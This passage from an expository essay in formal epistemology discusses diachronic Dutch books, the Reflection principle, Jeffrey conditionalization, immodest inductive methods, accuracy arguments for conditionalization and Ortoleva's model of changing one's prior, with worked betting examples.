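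If the guest stays sober, she makes only the two opening bets and loses 30 cents. In a world where she drinks, reaches 0.9 and loses the match, those two bets would earn her 60 cents, 30 on the conditional bet and 30 on the side bet. She would also have bought the bet back at midnight in that world, but the test counts only bets she makes in the actual world, so she passes as coherent. An agent that violates conditionalization fails the test, provided that, as Lewis assumed, it can't mistake its evidence. The test then covers only worlds that agree with what the agent has learned, and the bets lose in all of them.

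Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* shows that this result depends on what the guest knows about herself at midnight. Suppose she will know how confident she is, perhaps by noticing her reaction when someone offers her a bet. Her midnight credence is then part of her evidence. If she stays sober, the test now excludes worlds where she reaches 0.9, and her bets lose in every remaining world. The test therefore classifies her as incoherent, although the only change is that she will know her own credence, and it is hard to see how that could make her incoherent.

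In correspondence that Mahtani quotes, Briggs replied that such an agent is incoherent after all, because conditionalizing by luck isn't enough and a true conditionalizer is certain that she will conditionalize. Mahtani finds this too demanding. Her example is a spectator at a chess game who hears from a master that one player can force mate in two moves. The spectator works through the position quickly and correctly identifies the player, but she is incoherent by Briggs's standard because she isn't quite certain that she has reasoned well.

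Mahtani concludes that the Dutch books for conditionalization and Reflection either both work or both fail. This seems too quick, because Lewis's argument is about a plan that the agent endorses today, and the guest doesn't endorse her midnight price today. She values the bet at 30 cents, and nothing she accepts today puts its value at 90. The bets alone don't show this difference, since both Dutch books contain the same kinds of bet.

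### Knowing one's own credences

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine violations of Reflection that don't involve drugs or drink. An agent has credence 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain that it did. If it lands tails, she will fail to respond and stay at 1/2. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, higher than her present credence.

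One would expect her to notice that she isn't certain and infer that the coin landed tails. She might fail to do so for either of two reasons. An "unstable" agent knows that her credence in heads is 1/2 but no longer believes that heads would have made her certain. A "non-introspective" agent still believes this but doesn't know her own credence, so for all she knows, she is already certain of heads.

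A bookmaker who can see the agent's prices beats both. Before the toss, he buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If she later prices heads at $1, he makes no further bet and collects on his ticket. If she still prices it at 50 cents, the coin landed tails, so he sells her two tickets on heads that will pay nothing. He makes 50 cents either way. Beforehand, he knows only how her credences will depend on the toss, which she also knows, and he learns the result from her prices.

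The non-introspective agent can learn from her prices too. If she notices that she is about to post 50 cents, she can infer tails and change the price, but then she no longer violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if an agent knows that she reliably acts on her credences, a coherent violation of this kind disappears as soon as she acts in a way that reveals them. It can last only if the connection between credence and action is unreliable. Someone who finds herself accepting an even-money bet may have a credence of only 0.4 and be accepting because of random noise in her judgment, so she can't be certain what she believes from the choice alone.

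The result also depends on what the bookmaker may do. If he must fix every offer in advance, without reacting to the agent's prices or choices, he can still beat the unstable agent but not the non-introspective one. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether this restriction is fair. The restriction denies the bookmaker information that the agent might be able to use, but it also stops him from exploiting an agent for lacking a kind of self-knowledge she may be unable to get.

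### Which future selves deserve trust

Another way to test a future self is to ask whether the agent would let it make decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that expects to conditionalize, and then to choose the act with the highest expected value, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. If it chooses now, it has to pick one act for every possible piece of evidence. If it waits, it can pick the best act for each, and it can still pick the original act if that remains best. In symbols, where a ranges over acts and E over the possible evidence,

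maxₐ Σ P(E) × value(a | E) ≤ Σ P(E) × maxₐ value(a | E).

Suppose someone offers the coin observer a bet that wins $1 if the coin is two-headed and loses $1.20 if it is fair. At a credence of 1/2, the bet has an expected value of −10 cents, so she would decline it. If she can see one toss first, she will accept after heads, when the bet is worth about 27 cents, and decline after tails. Heads has probability 3/4, so waiting is worth 20 cents.

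The darts player doesn't satisfy Good's assumptions. If she waits until midnight to decide on an even-money $1 bet on the match, and drinks, she will accept it. By her current beliefs, the bet in that case has an expected value of −40 cents. She therefore has reason to decide now, or to leave her wallet at home so that she can't bet later.

Kevin Dorst and his co-authors built a theory of deference on this idea in *Deference Done Better* (2021). As Zollman and Dorst state the condition, an agent values its future credences if, for every decision it might face, it would be at least as happy to let its future self choose as to choose now. For agents who always know their own credences, this is equivalent to Reflection. Other agents can value their future credences while violating Reflection. The non-introspective agent will either become certain of the truth or keep her current credences, so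 she loses nothing by waiting. She would now decline a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.20 on tails, and her later self will accept it only if the coin has landed heads. Waiting is therefore worth 50 cents to her, even though she violates Reflection.

She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the result and staying at 1/2 whatever happens, but then waiting would have no value. Raising her present credence to 0.75 would not satisfy it either. If she would still keep her present credence after tails, her expected future credence would rise to about 0.94, and the two would match only if she were certain that a fair coin will land heads. The preference for waiting seems the better guide here, because it favours an agent that learns something over one that satisfies Reflection by learning nothing.

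### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will become certain of some piece of evidence. Jeffrey doubted that experience usually works this way. In his standard example, a person sees a cloth by candlelight and comes to think it is probably green, without being certain of any proposition that captures what she saw. She could say "it looked greenish", but many glimpses would fit that description, and they wouldn't all support the same credence.

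The averaging rule that the coin observer used after her glimpse in bad light extends to any set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on. If the experience changes her credences in them to q₁, q₂ and so on, her new credence in any other proposition H is

C₁(H) = Σ C₀(H | Eᵢ) × qᵢ.

Suppose a dealer wants to know whether a cloth came from a particular mill. She has the following credences before and after seeing it by candlelight:

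| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Credence in the mill, given the colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Violet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Her credence that the cloth came from the mill starts at 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46 and falls to 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.35. If she had become certain that the cloth was green, her credence would have fallen to 0.2, as conditionalization requires.

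The rule assumes that the last column stays the same, a condition called rigidity. If the candlelight also shows her a weave typical of the mill, she has evidence on the question beyond the colour, and the formula gives the wrong answer.

The rule also takes the new credences as given, so a traditional Bayesian will ask where the 0.7 came from. Abram Demski, who defends Jeffrey's view in a talk on the lessons he draws from it for the theory of rational agents, replies that conditionalization doesn't explain where observations come from either. He prefers Judea Pearl's version, called virtual evidence, which specifies how strongly an experience supports each possibility rather than the credences that result. The dealer's glimpse took the odds on green from 1:1 to 7:3, so it multiplied them by 7/3. A second, independent glimpse of the same strength would take the odds to 49:9, a credence of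 about 0.84.

In his betting argument for Jeffrey's rule, Skyrms supposes that the dealer will later learn the cloth's colour in daylight. If she plans for the candlelight to raise her credence in the mill given green from 0.2 to 0.3, the bookmaker can buy a bet conditional on green from her for 20 cents now and sell it back for 30 if daylight shows green. With the usual side bet, she is certain to lose 5 cents.

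Gallow objects that this argument needs more premises than its defenders state. Many experiences are never followed by certainty, so its defenders have to explain why a rule that would be exploitable if certainty followed is irrational even when it doesn't. The argument also assumes that all the shifts the agent might undergo concern the same set of possibilities. Suppose the dealer knows that either her credence that the cloth is green or blue will rise from 0.8 to 0.9, or her credence that it is blue or violet will rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If she follows Jeffrey's rule, her credence in blue will rise from 0.30 to about 0.34 in the first case and to 0.36 in the second. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on blue from her today and sell it back to her at a profit after either shift.

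The dealer's fault shows up as a violation of Reflection, since she can foresee that her credence in blue will rise. But she can't fix it just by raising that credence today. Gallow describes a similar problem, which Hild noticed, with conditionalizing on overlapping evidence. The participant in the green-sphere experiment expects her credence to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever she learns. If she raises it to 1/2 now, she will expect it to rise to 2/3, and if she raises it to 2/3, she will expect it to rise to 4/5. She has to change how she will respond to the evidence, for instance by taking into account which of the two pieces of evidence she received.

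### Changing one's mind without a rule

Jeffrey went further and rejected the idea that every rational change must follow a rule fixed in advance, whether conditionalization or his own. He called this position radical probabilism. Demski explains it by separating two assumptions in the usual Dutch book argument. The first is that the agent will become certain of a proposition summing up everything it has learned. The second is that it knows beforehand how it would respond. If both hold, the agent has to conditionalize. If only the second holds, it has to use Jeffrey's rule. If the agent doesn't know how it will respond, Kaplan and Harman's point against Lewis applies, and an equally informed bookmaker can't exploit the change. The agent may then change any credence to any other, except that it may not raise one from 0.

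Demski is mainly interested in belief changes that come from thinking. The mathematician who spends a week on her conjecture may observe nothing new and still have good reason to change her mind. An agent may also lose confidence in a model because the data look less likely than the agent expected, even if it has no better model.

The betting argument still constrains what the agent expects. Suppose the dealer's credence in the mill is 0.46 today, and she intends to sleep on it. She doesn't know what she will think tomorrow, but her expected credence is 0.50. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on the mill from her for 46 cents. He also sells her, for 50 cents, a promise to pay her tomorrow whatever her price for that ticket is then. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her at her new price and uses the money to keep his promise. He keeps 4 cents whatever her new credence is. He needs to know her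 present credences, including her expectation about tomorrow, but not how she will change her mind.

So the Dutch book rules out drift that the agent itself expects. It also rules out some changes with no expected drift, such as moving to 0.9 or 0.1 on the toss of an irrelevant coin. The agent knows that its later credence will carry no information about the rain, so a bookmaker can exploit the agent using a bet conditional on that credence reaching 0.9.

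Demski adds that an agent must not change its mind back and forth forever, since a bookmaker could keep buying when its price is low and selling when it is high. An agent that always satisfies Reflection is certain that its credence will settle down, because its credence is a martingale with values between 0 and 1, and by a standard theorem such a martingale converges with probability 1. If the credence keeps swinging anyway, the bookmaker profits only by betting on something the agent considered impossible. Whether such a bookmaker should count comes up again for logical inductors.

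### When a change counts as learning

Huttegger defends Reflection for changes of this kind but does not claim that it applies to agents who are drugged or drunk. He holds that any agent that considers itself to be updating rationally must satisfy Reflection, even if it cannot describe what it will learn, a situation Skyrms calls black-box learning. The mathematics requires only a quantity for the agent's later credence in A and a range of possibilities detailed enough to include each value that credence might take. If the agent regards its later credence as its best future estimate of whether A is true, and learns that estimate and nothing else, it should adopt it.

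This makes Reflection a good test of whether an agent regards a coming change as learning. The mathematician passes if her credence now, supposing that a week's thought will leave her at 0.8, is 0.8. The guest fails the corresponding test for midnight because she doesn't regard the effect of drink as learning. Neither has to state a rule for the change. But Reflection applies only to propositions the agent can already express. The physics student who has never heard of general relativity can't ask what her later credence in it will be, so Reflection gives her no guidance about it.

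Even where Reflection applies, it doesn't guarantee that changes in belief are good ones. A man who never changes his mind about the weather satisfies it. So does a man who believes that his morning mood is a reliable guide to the afternoon's weather. He moves to 0.9 for sunshine if he wakes up cheerful and to 0.1 if he wakes up gloomy, because he thinks the sun comes out nine times in ten on cheerful mornings and once in ten on gloomy ones. He would rather wait for his mood before deciding whether to plan a picnic, and no bookmaker who shares his opinions can beat him. But if his moods have nothing to do with the weather, he will lose a lot of money to anyone with a good forecast.

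The same limitation affects an agent that considers adopting new standards of evidence. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that enrolling would probably bring her credence in God's existence to 0.9. If she thinks the university would corrupt her judgment, she should give her future credence little weight. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, her current credence in God's existence, conditional on her reaching 0.9, should be 0.9. If she expects some of both, she should correct for the expected distortion, as with the magician.

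Her present standards determine which of these descriptions she accepts, and those standards may be what needs correcting. Briggs acknowledges that the account also can't accommodate an education that gives the student good reason to question conditionalization itself, because the proof of the qualified principle assumes she is certain that conditionalization is right. An agent with that certainty can trust a future self that has noticed more evidence or thought for longer, but it can't regard adopting a different update rule as an improvement.

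## Rules that recommend themselves and rules that recommend rivals

An agent considering replacing its update rule has to estimate how well each candidate would do, and it needs a rule to make those estimates. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis compares the agent to a shopper choosing between consumer magazines that also rank one another. The shopper can't use the rankings to pick a magazine without first deciding which magazine's rankings to trust.

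An inductive method, in Lewis's sense, is any systematic way of letting evidence determine degrees of belief, such as conditionalization with a particular prior. Because a method assigns probabilities to hypotheses, it also assigns an expected accuracy to each inductive method, including itself. It "recommends" a method if no other has higher expected accuracy by its probabilities, and it is immodest if it recommends itself. Whether a method is immodest can depend on the evidence, the rivals under consideration, and how the agent measures accuracy.

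Suppose an agent trusts a method that isn't immodest. Some rival is then more accurate by the probabilities the agent trusts, so if it wants accuracy it should switch. The same question arises about the new method, and the agent can stop only when it reaches an immodest one. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust, but he doesn't think it is sufficient. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes".

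### Carnap's lambda methods

How much immodesty helps in choosing a method depends on how many methods have it. Lewis worked this out for a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and an agent has examined s things and found sᵢ of kind i. Its probability that the next thing is of kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

The agent reasons as if it had seen λ extra things, divided equally among the kinds, so a higher λ makes it more cautious about generalising from its sample. If balls come in two colours and 8 of the 10 examined are red, the probability that the next is red is 0.8 for λ = 0, 0.75 for λ = 2 and 0.65 for λ = 10. The method with λ = 0 is called the straight rule, and its probabilities equal the frequencies in the sample.

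Carnap measured the accuracy of these methods by how well they estimate the proportion of each kind from samples of a fixed size, using the average squared error. A low λ makes the estimates vary with the luck of the sample, while a high λ pulls them towards equal proportions, which is bad if the true proportions are unequal. The best λ therefore depends on how uniform the agent expects the world to be. Let R be the expected sum of the squared proportions, which is 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/k if the kinds are equally common. Lewis shows that the recommended value is

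λ′ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k).

Suppose an agent with no evidence uses λ = 2 for a bag of ten balls, each red or white. The method's formula gives a probability of 2/3 that two different balls have the same colour. R, the probability that two random draws match if the first ball is put back, is therefore 1/10 + 9/10 × 2/3 = 0.7. This makes the recommended value, λ′, 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the agent keeps switching to the recommended value, that value falls to 1.17, then 0.95, and so on towards 0. Only the straight rule (λ = 0) recommends itself in this case.

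Lewis proved that exactly one lambda method is immodest on any given sample, and that this method is the straight rule if the sample is empty or contains only one kind. If the sample is one red ball and one white ball from the bag of ten, the immodest value of lambda is about 6. That seems reasonably cautious, but the straight rule is absurd. It makes the agent certain after a single red ball that the next will be red, and certain with no evidence that any two balls match.

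If only immodest lambda methods were acceptable, an agent with an empty or uniform sample would have no acceptable method. Lewis wanted to keep immodesty, so he suggested looking beyond the lambda methods or, preferably, changing the measure of accuracy. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) reports Stephen Spielman's remedy, which is to ignore circumstances the evidence has ruled out when estimating accuracy. Spielman proved that with this change every lambda method is immodest on any evidence, so immodesty no longer helps the agent choose among them.

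### How the measure decides

The choice of measure matters similarly for a single credence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in rain and compares keeping that credence with becoming certain.

| Credence adopted | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

An agent that thinks rain is more likely than not should become certain of rain if it wants to minimise its expected absolute error, even though it has learned nothing new. Once certain, it has no reason to change its credence again. Under absolute error, the only credences that recommend themselves are 0, 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 does so only because an agent with that credence expects the same error from every credence. Squared error is strictly proper, so under it every credence recommends itself.

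This makes it hard to use immodesty as independent support for probabilistic credences. Someone who picks a strictly proper measure because it makes them immodest can't then count their immodesty as further evidence for their credences. Lewis openly reasoned in this direction, and thought that an easy escape from the straight rule was itself a good reason to reject Carnap's measure. The same reasoning seems reasonable for absolute error, since a measure that rewards groundless certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. But rejecting it on these grounds relies on a view about which credences are sensible, and that view doesn't come from the measure.

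### Accuracy arguments for conditionalization

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, applied this way of measuring accuracy to plans for updating. Before the evidence arrives, an agent can work out how inaccurate it expects each plan to leave it. For the coin observer's credence that the coin is two-headed, the expected squared error is

- conditionalization: 3/4 × 0.222 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.167
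- the halfway rule: 3/4 × 0.229 + 1/4 × 0.0625 = 0.188
- never updating: 0.25.

The general proof divides the possibilities according to what the agent would learn in them. A plan's expected inaccuracy is

Σ P(E) × (expected inaccuracy, by the credences P(· | E), of what the plan prescribes after E).

Under a strictly proper measure, expected accuracy calculated with the credences P(· | E) is higher for those credences than for any others. Each term is therefore smallest if the agent plans to adopt them on learning E, as conditionalization requires. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents an earlier argument by Peter Brown that has the same structure but uses practical payoffs, much like Good's argument for looking at free evidence before deciding.

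Like Lewis's Dutch book, the proof supports a plan but leaves open whether the agent must carry it out. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) consider two ways to argue that it must. The first adds a principle against abandoning plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. The second has the agent keep using its old credences to evaluate its options after learning E, but Pettigrew and Briggs point out that those credences don't take E into account, so it is unclear why the agent should still rely on them.

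Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb proposed an argument that uses the old credences but counts only the possibilities compatible with E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that, under a strictly proper measure, conditionalizing is the best option by this standard. Pettigrew later gave up the argument, then returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument gives an agent that accepts the standard a reason to conditionalize when it learns E, but an agent that has come to distrust its old credences still needs a reason to use them even in this restricted way.

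Pettigrew and Briggs also object that a plan with poor expected accuracy is foolhardy but not inconsistent, since it may still turn out to be accurate, just as a lottery ticket may win. Some decision theorists also reject the requirement to maximise expected value because it leaves too little room for aversion to risk. Pettigrew and Briggs instead argue from dominance. They evaluate a prior and a plan together, and show that if the plan isn't to conditionalize on that prior, some other pair is more accurate whatever happens.

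The agent from the ten-cent Dutch book illustrates this. It has credence 0.3 that E and H are both true, 0.2 that E is true and H false, and 0.5 that E is false, and it plans to have credence 0.8 in H after E. A rival agent has credences of 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52 in the same three possibilities and plans to conditionalize, which would give it a credence of about 0.73 in H after E. Both plan to be certain of whether E is true once they learn it. Adding the squared errors of each agent's earlier and later credences in the three possibilities gives these totals:

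| Outcome | Plans to move to 0.8 | Rival that conditionalizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E and H true | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| E true, H false | 2.260 | 2.213 |
| E false | 0.380 | 0.370 |

The rival does better in every case, but it has a different prior as well as a different plan. If the first agent kept its prior and planned to move to 0.6 instead, it would do worse than before whenever E and H were both true. The dominance argument therefore shows that the combination is faulty, but not which part to change. Pettigrew and Briggs note that an agent stuck with an unreasonable attitude may have to choose between being consistent with it and being more reasonable elsewhere.

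The expected-accuracy argument also assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions. Miriam Schoenfield showed that without this assumption, conditionalization may not maximize expected accuracy. In the green-sphere experiment, the participant learns either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Either way, conditionalizing raises her credence that it is a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. This gives her an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.222 if she had stayed at 1/3.

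After conditionalizing on "green", she is also unsure what she has learned, because if the object is a green sphere she might have felt its shape in the dark. Schoenfield shows that an agent maximises expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the proposition that it learned E, instead of on E itself. If a green sphere was equally likely to be in a lit or a dark room, this keeps the participant's credence at 1/3. But it also makes her certain of what she learned, so it does little to help someone who can't tell what she has learned.

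### Can a rule recommend a competitor?

Lewis holds that an agent has a reason to abandon a method it trusts if that method isn't immodest. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007; published in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*, 2010), Elga argues that a method that recommends a competitor is incoherent. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which tells them to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice.

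Inductive methods can have the same problem. Suppose methods M and N prescribe different beliefs after lightning followed by a rainbow. If M also prescribes switching to N after lightning, it prescribes two incompatible responses to the same experience.

Elga applies this to the conciliatory view of disagreement, on which a person should move at least part of the way towards the opinion of an equally well-informed and capable friend who disagrees with her. The view is attractive for disagreements about tomorrow's weather. But if the friend rejects the conciliatory view itself, following it requires the person to move towards a competing view about how to handle disagreement. Elga thinks this is a problem even if she only becomes less confident in the conciliatory view, because that should also change how she responds to later disagreements.

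His solution is to make an exception for disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He defends this seemingly arbitrary exception by arguing that every fundamental method, one that no other method governs, has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. He compares a critic of the exception to a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always ranks itself first. The editors can reply that they couldn't consistently offer their advice on toasters while claiming that contrary advice was better.

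Elga's argument rules out only a method that prescribes a switch and also prescribes carrying on as before, so it leaves more room for change than the word "dogmatic" suggests. M would be consistent if it dropped its own instruction for the rainbow and kept the instruction to switch. The two methods and the instruction to switch would then amount to a single rule, as with the observer who planned to adopt the halfway rule after two heads. Such a rule may still violate conditionalization, but it doesn't give conflicting advice.

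Bradley (2019) objects in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* that Elga never shows that the conciliatory rule is fundamental. A consumer magazine's advice isn't fundamental, since if the editor of *Consumer Reports* knows that a rival has a bigger budget and bases its ratings on more evidence, she should tell her readers to prefer the rival's recommendations. Bradley also cites David Christensen's doubt about Elga's exception. If he accepted the exception, a philosopher who considers himself only moderately reliable about philosophy would have to think himself unusually safe from error on this one question, even when philosophers he considers better disagree.

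Bradley suggests that epistemic rules include hedges. A person should believe that a table is red if it looks red, unless she has evidence that her sight is misleading, for example because she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red. She should believe what others tell her unless she has evidence against relying on testimony. If someone trustworthy tells her not to rely on testimony, she should become less confident that the rule applies to her, and if her confidence falls far enough, the rule no longer applies. Elga's exception would require her to ignore this evidence.

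The list of hedges may be infinitely long. Bradley calls the complete list the Uber-rule and holds that even this is open to doubt, since an agent could receive misleading evidence against it. His account seems better than Elga's at explaining why a rational person might lose confidence in a rule she has good reason to follow. But a rule that covers every situation also covers the one in which she doubts it, so it can specify how she should respond to the doubt without recommending a rival rule, and Elga could accept this.

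Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, argues that following a rule doesn't require believing in it. He borrows John Austin's remark that a utilitarian need not think about the common good while kissing his mistress. Similarly, someone can suspend judgment about the conciliatory view and still be conciliatory. Elga needs the further premise that confidence in a method and use of it should change together, which Littlejohn thinks is open to challenge. He also notes that the alleged fault differs from the one Lewis described, because moving towards a friend's view of disagreement doesn't mean expecting that view to be more accurate.

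### Is self-recommendation evidence?

Suppose one forecaster has credence 0.7 in rain and another has credence 0.2. The first expects a squared error of 0.21 for herself and 0.46 for her colleague, while the second expects 0.16 for himself and 0.41 for her. Each expects the other's error to be larger by 0.25, the square of the difference between their credences, so a third person who doesn't know the weather learns nothing from this about whom to believe.

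Under a strictly proper measure of accuracy, every coherent agent that conditionalizes recommends its own way of updating, provided that it will learn one item from a list of exclusive possibilities. This includes an agent that becomes less confident that the next raven will be black each time it sees a black one. Since bad rules recommend themselves as readily as good ones under these conditions, the fact that a rule recommends itself is no evidence that it is good. If a rule doesn't recommend itself, though, that is a reason to look for another. Some decision theories fail a similar test, because an agent that follows one of them would choose to follow a different theory.

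The test also compares rules that have the same evidence to work with. The coin observer expects a squared error of 0.25 if she has to answer now and 0.167 if she can see a toss first, so she would rather rely on her better-informed future self. This gives her no reason to change her rule, because her future self will have used the same one. Similarly, if a rival magazine differs only in having tested more toasters, Bradley's editor can defer to its ratings and still think that her own magazine would have drawn the right conclusions from the same tests.

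Lewis thought that immodest methods would have to be judged against each other on other grounds. We could compare how accurate their past predictions were, since a bad method can fail that test. But the agent must still judge how well past success predicts future success, and someone who trusts crystal balls can consult one about that too.

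## Replacing the prior after a surprise or a new concept

An agent can recommend its own update rule and still receive evidence for which the rule gives no answer. The usual definition of conditional probability fails for evidence of probability 0, so someone who is certain that a coin will land heads or tails has no credences conditional on it landing on its edge. Kolmogorov's definition doesn't help, because it places no constraint on credences after a single result of probability 0.

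New concepts cause a different problem. Before the physics student heard of general relativity, she had no credence in it, not even 0, so her old credences couldn't determine a new one.

Sometimes conditionalization gives an answer that hardly anyone would accept. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes someone who is certain that a coin is fair and then sees it land heads 100 times in a row. If he conditionalizes, his credence in another head is still 1/2. He could have started with a prior that allowed for biased coins, but he would have the same problem if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. Weinstein thinks that making him plan for every pattern in advance is like making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move.

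### Testing the prior

The economist Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposed a rule for such cases, and the published version of his paper appeared in 2012. The agent has several priors in mind and gives each a weight for how plausible it is. Ortoleva calls these weights a prior over priors. The agent also has a threshold, which can be 0 or any number between 0 and 1. It begins by adopting the prior with the greatest weight and ignoring the others. What it does on learning E depends on the threshold:

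- If the adopted prior gave E a probability above the threshold, the agent conditionalizes that prior on E.
- Otherwise, it multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to E, adopts the prior with the highest product, and conditionalizes that one on E.

For example, a tester might give weight 0.9 to the prior on which a coin is fair and 0.1 to the prior on which it is two-headed, with a threshold of 0.05. She starts with the fair prior. Four heads in a row have probability 1/16 under that prior, which is above her threshold, so she keeps it. A fifth head lowers the probability to 1/32, or about 0.03, so she multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it gives to five heads. The result is 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.028 for the fair prior and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed prior, which is 78% of the total. She adopts the two-headed prior and becomes certain that the sixth toss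 will land heads.

A more orthodox agent, the mixer, would use the same two weights as credences from the start and conditionalize.

| Heads in a row so far | Tester's credence in another head | Mixer's credence in another head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The tester reacts late and then too strongly, because she ignores the fair coin after the fifth head even though it still has 22% of the weight. Ortoleva acknowledges that under the standard theory she should average her priors. He suggests that people use one at a time because working out each model's predictions takes effort, and because simple models sometimes predict better than complicated ones that fit the noise in the data.

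A bookmaker who knows the tester's weights and threshold can exploit her, even if he knows no more about the coin than she does. Before the first toss, he pays her 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the sixth toss lands heads and is void unless the first five all land heads. If those five do land heads, he sells the bet back to her for $1. With the usual side bet, the sure-loss formula gives a loss of 1/32 × $0.50, or about 1.6 cents, however the coin lands. He has no such strategy against the mixer.

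### What the replacement axiom rules out

Economists often derive conditionalization from dynamic consistency. This condition requires that, if E has positive probability and two plans have the same payoffs when E is false, the agent's preference between them stays the same after learning E. The tester violates this condition. Before the first toss, she would turn down a bet at 60 cents on the sixth toss that is void unless the first five land heads. After five heads, she would gladly accept it.

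Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a condition he calls dynamic coherence, which forbids some circular reactions to evidence. Suppose that learning A₁ would make the agent certain of A₂, learning A₂ would make it certain of A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, which would make it certain of A₁. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning Aₙ as after learning A₁. Ortoleva proves that some set of weights and some threshold describe an agent's behaviour if and only if the agent satisfies this condition, maximises expected utility both before and after learning, and ignores payoffs in cases the evidence rules out. The threshold can be 0 exactly when the agent also satisfies dynamic consistency.

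Weinstein objects that dynamic coherence rules out almost nothing. If an agent always gives some credence to every possibility its evidence leaves open, then learning A₁ makes it certain of A₂ only if A₁ is part of A₂. A circle of such events can exist only if they are all the same event, and then the condition holds trivially. Some choice of Ortoleva's weights will therefore fit nearly any pattern of belief change. Ortoleva points out that the model would have no content if he didn't require a single best prior after every piece of evidence, because equal weights on all priors would fit any agent that maximises expected utility.

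*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) proves that the same conditions describe every agent that adopts the belief closest to its prior among those compatible with the evidence. The conditions are permissive because the agent may use its own measure of distance. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the agent divides the probability of the excluded possibilities equally among the rest. The coin observer who started at 1/2 would then move to 5/8 after one head instead of 2/3, and would lose about 3 cents on the dollar to Lewis's bookmaker. Dynamic coherence therefore does not protect an agent against a Dutch book. Ortoleva offers it mainly as a description of people, who tend to overreact to dramatic news.

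### The cost of rare changes

The tester loses little because she seldom changes her prior. Weinstein proves a general version of this for an agent that makes one of finitely many possible observations in each of a fixed number of periods. The agent has credences about the whole sequence after every possible history, values bets by their expected payoff, and accepts any bet that it considers fair or better when the bookmaker offers it. Weinstein calls a history a paradigm shift if the agent's credences there differ from what conditionalizing on the latest observation would have produced. Let α be the agent's initial probability of ever reaching a paradigm shift. Let M be the most it could gain or lose in total, on any one sequence of observations, from bets it makes after a shift. Then

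guaranteed loss ≤ α × M.

An agent that thinks it has a 5% chance of ever shifting, and limits its later gains and losses to $100, can't face a guaranteed loss of more than $5. The proof calculates expected values from the agent's initial credences. The agent conditionalizes until its first shift, so every bet it accepts before then has an expected value of at least zero. Bets it makes after a shift matter only in the sequences that contain one. These sequences have total probability α (5% in the example), and the agent loses at most M ($100) on the later bets in any of them, so its expected loss is at most α × M ($5). A guaranteed loss can't be larger than the expected loss, so it has the same limit.

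For the tester, α is 1/32. A bookmaker can get close to the limit with a $1 bet on the next ten tosses all landing heads, instead of just the sixth. Before the first five tosses, the tester's price for that bet, conditional on five heads, is about a tenth of a cent. After five heads, her price is $1, so he can secure almost 3.1 cents. The limit applies even if the bookmaker knows how the agent will react to every history and the agent doesn't.

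The agent has to keep the overall probability of shifting low, which is harder than making each shift follow an improbable event. Every sequence of five tosses has probability 1/32 for a fair coin, so the tester reconsiders her prior after five tosses whatever happens. This does no harm if a two-headed coin is the only alternative, because a single tail rules it out and she chooses the fair prior again. But suppose she gives the fair coin a weight of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 almost equally among 32 rigged devices, each of which repeats its own pattern of five tosses forever. Whatever she sees, the matching device then scores about 0.019 and the fair coin 0.0125, so she always switches and becomes certain that the sixth toss will match the first. The bookmaker can buy a bet on that match from her for 50 cents and sell it back for $1 every time. Weinstein compares this to the statistical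 error of testing many hypotheses without correcting for their number.

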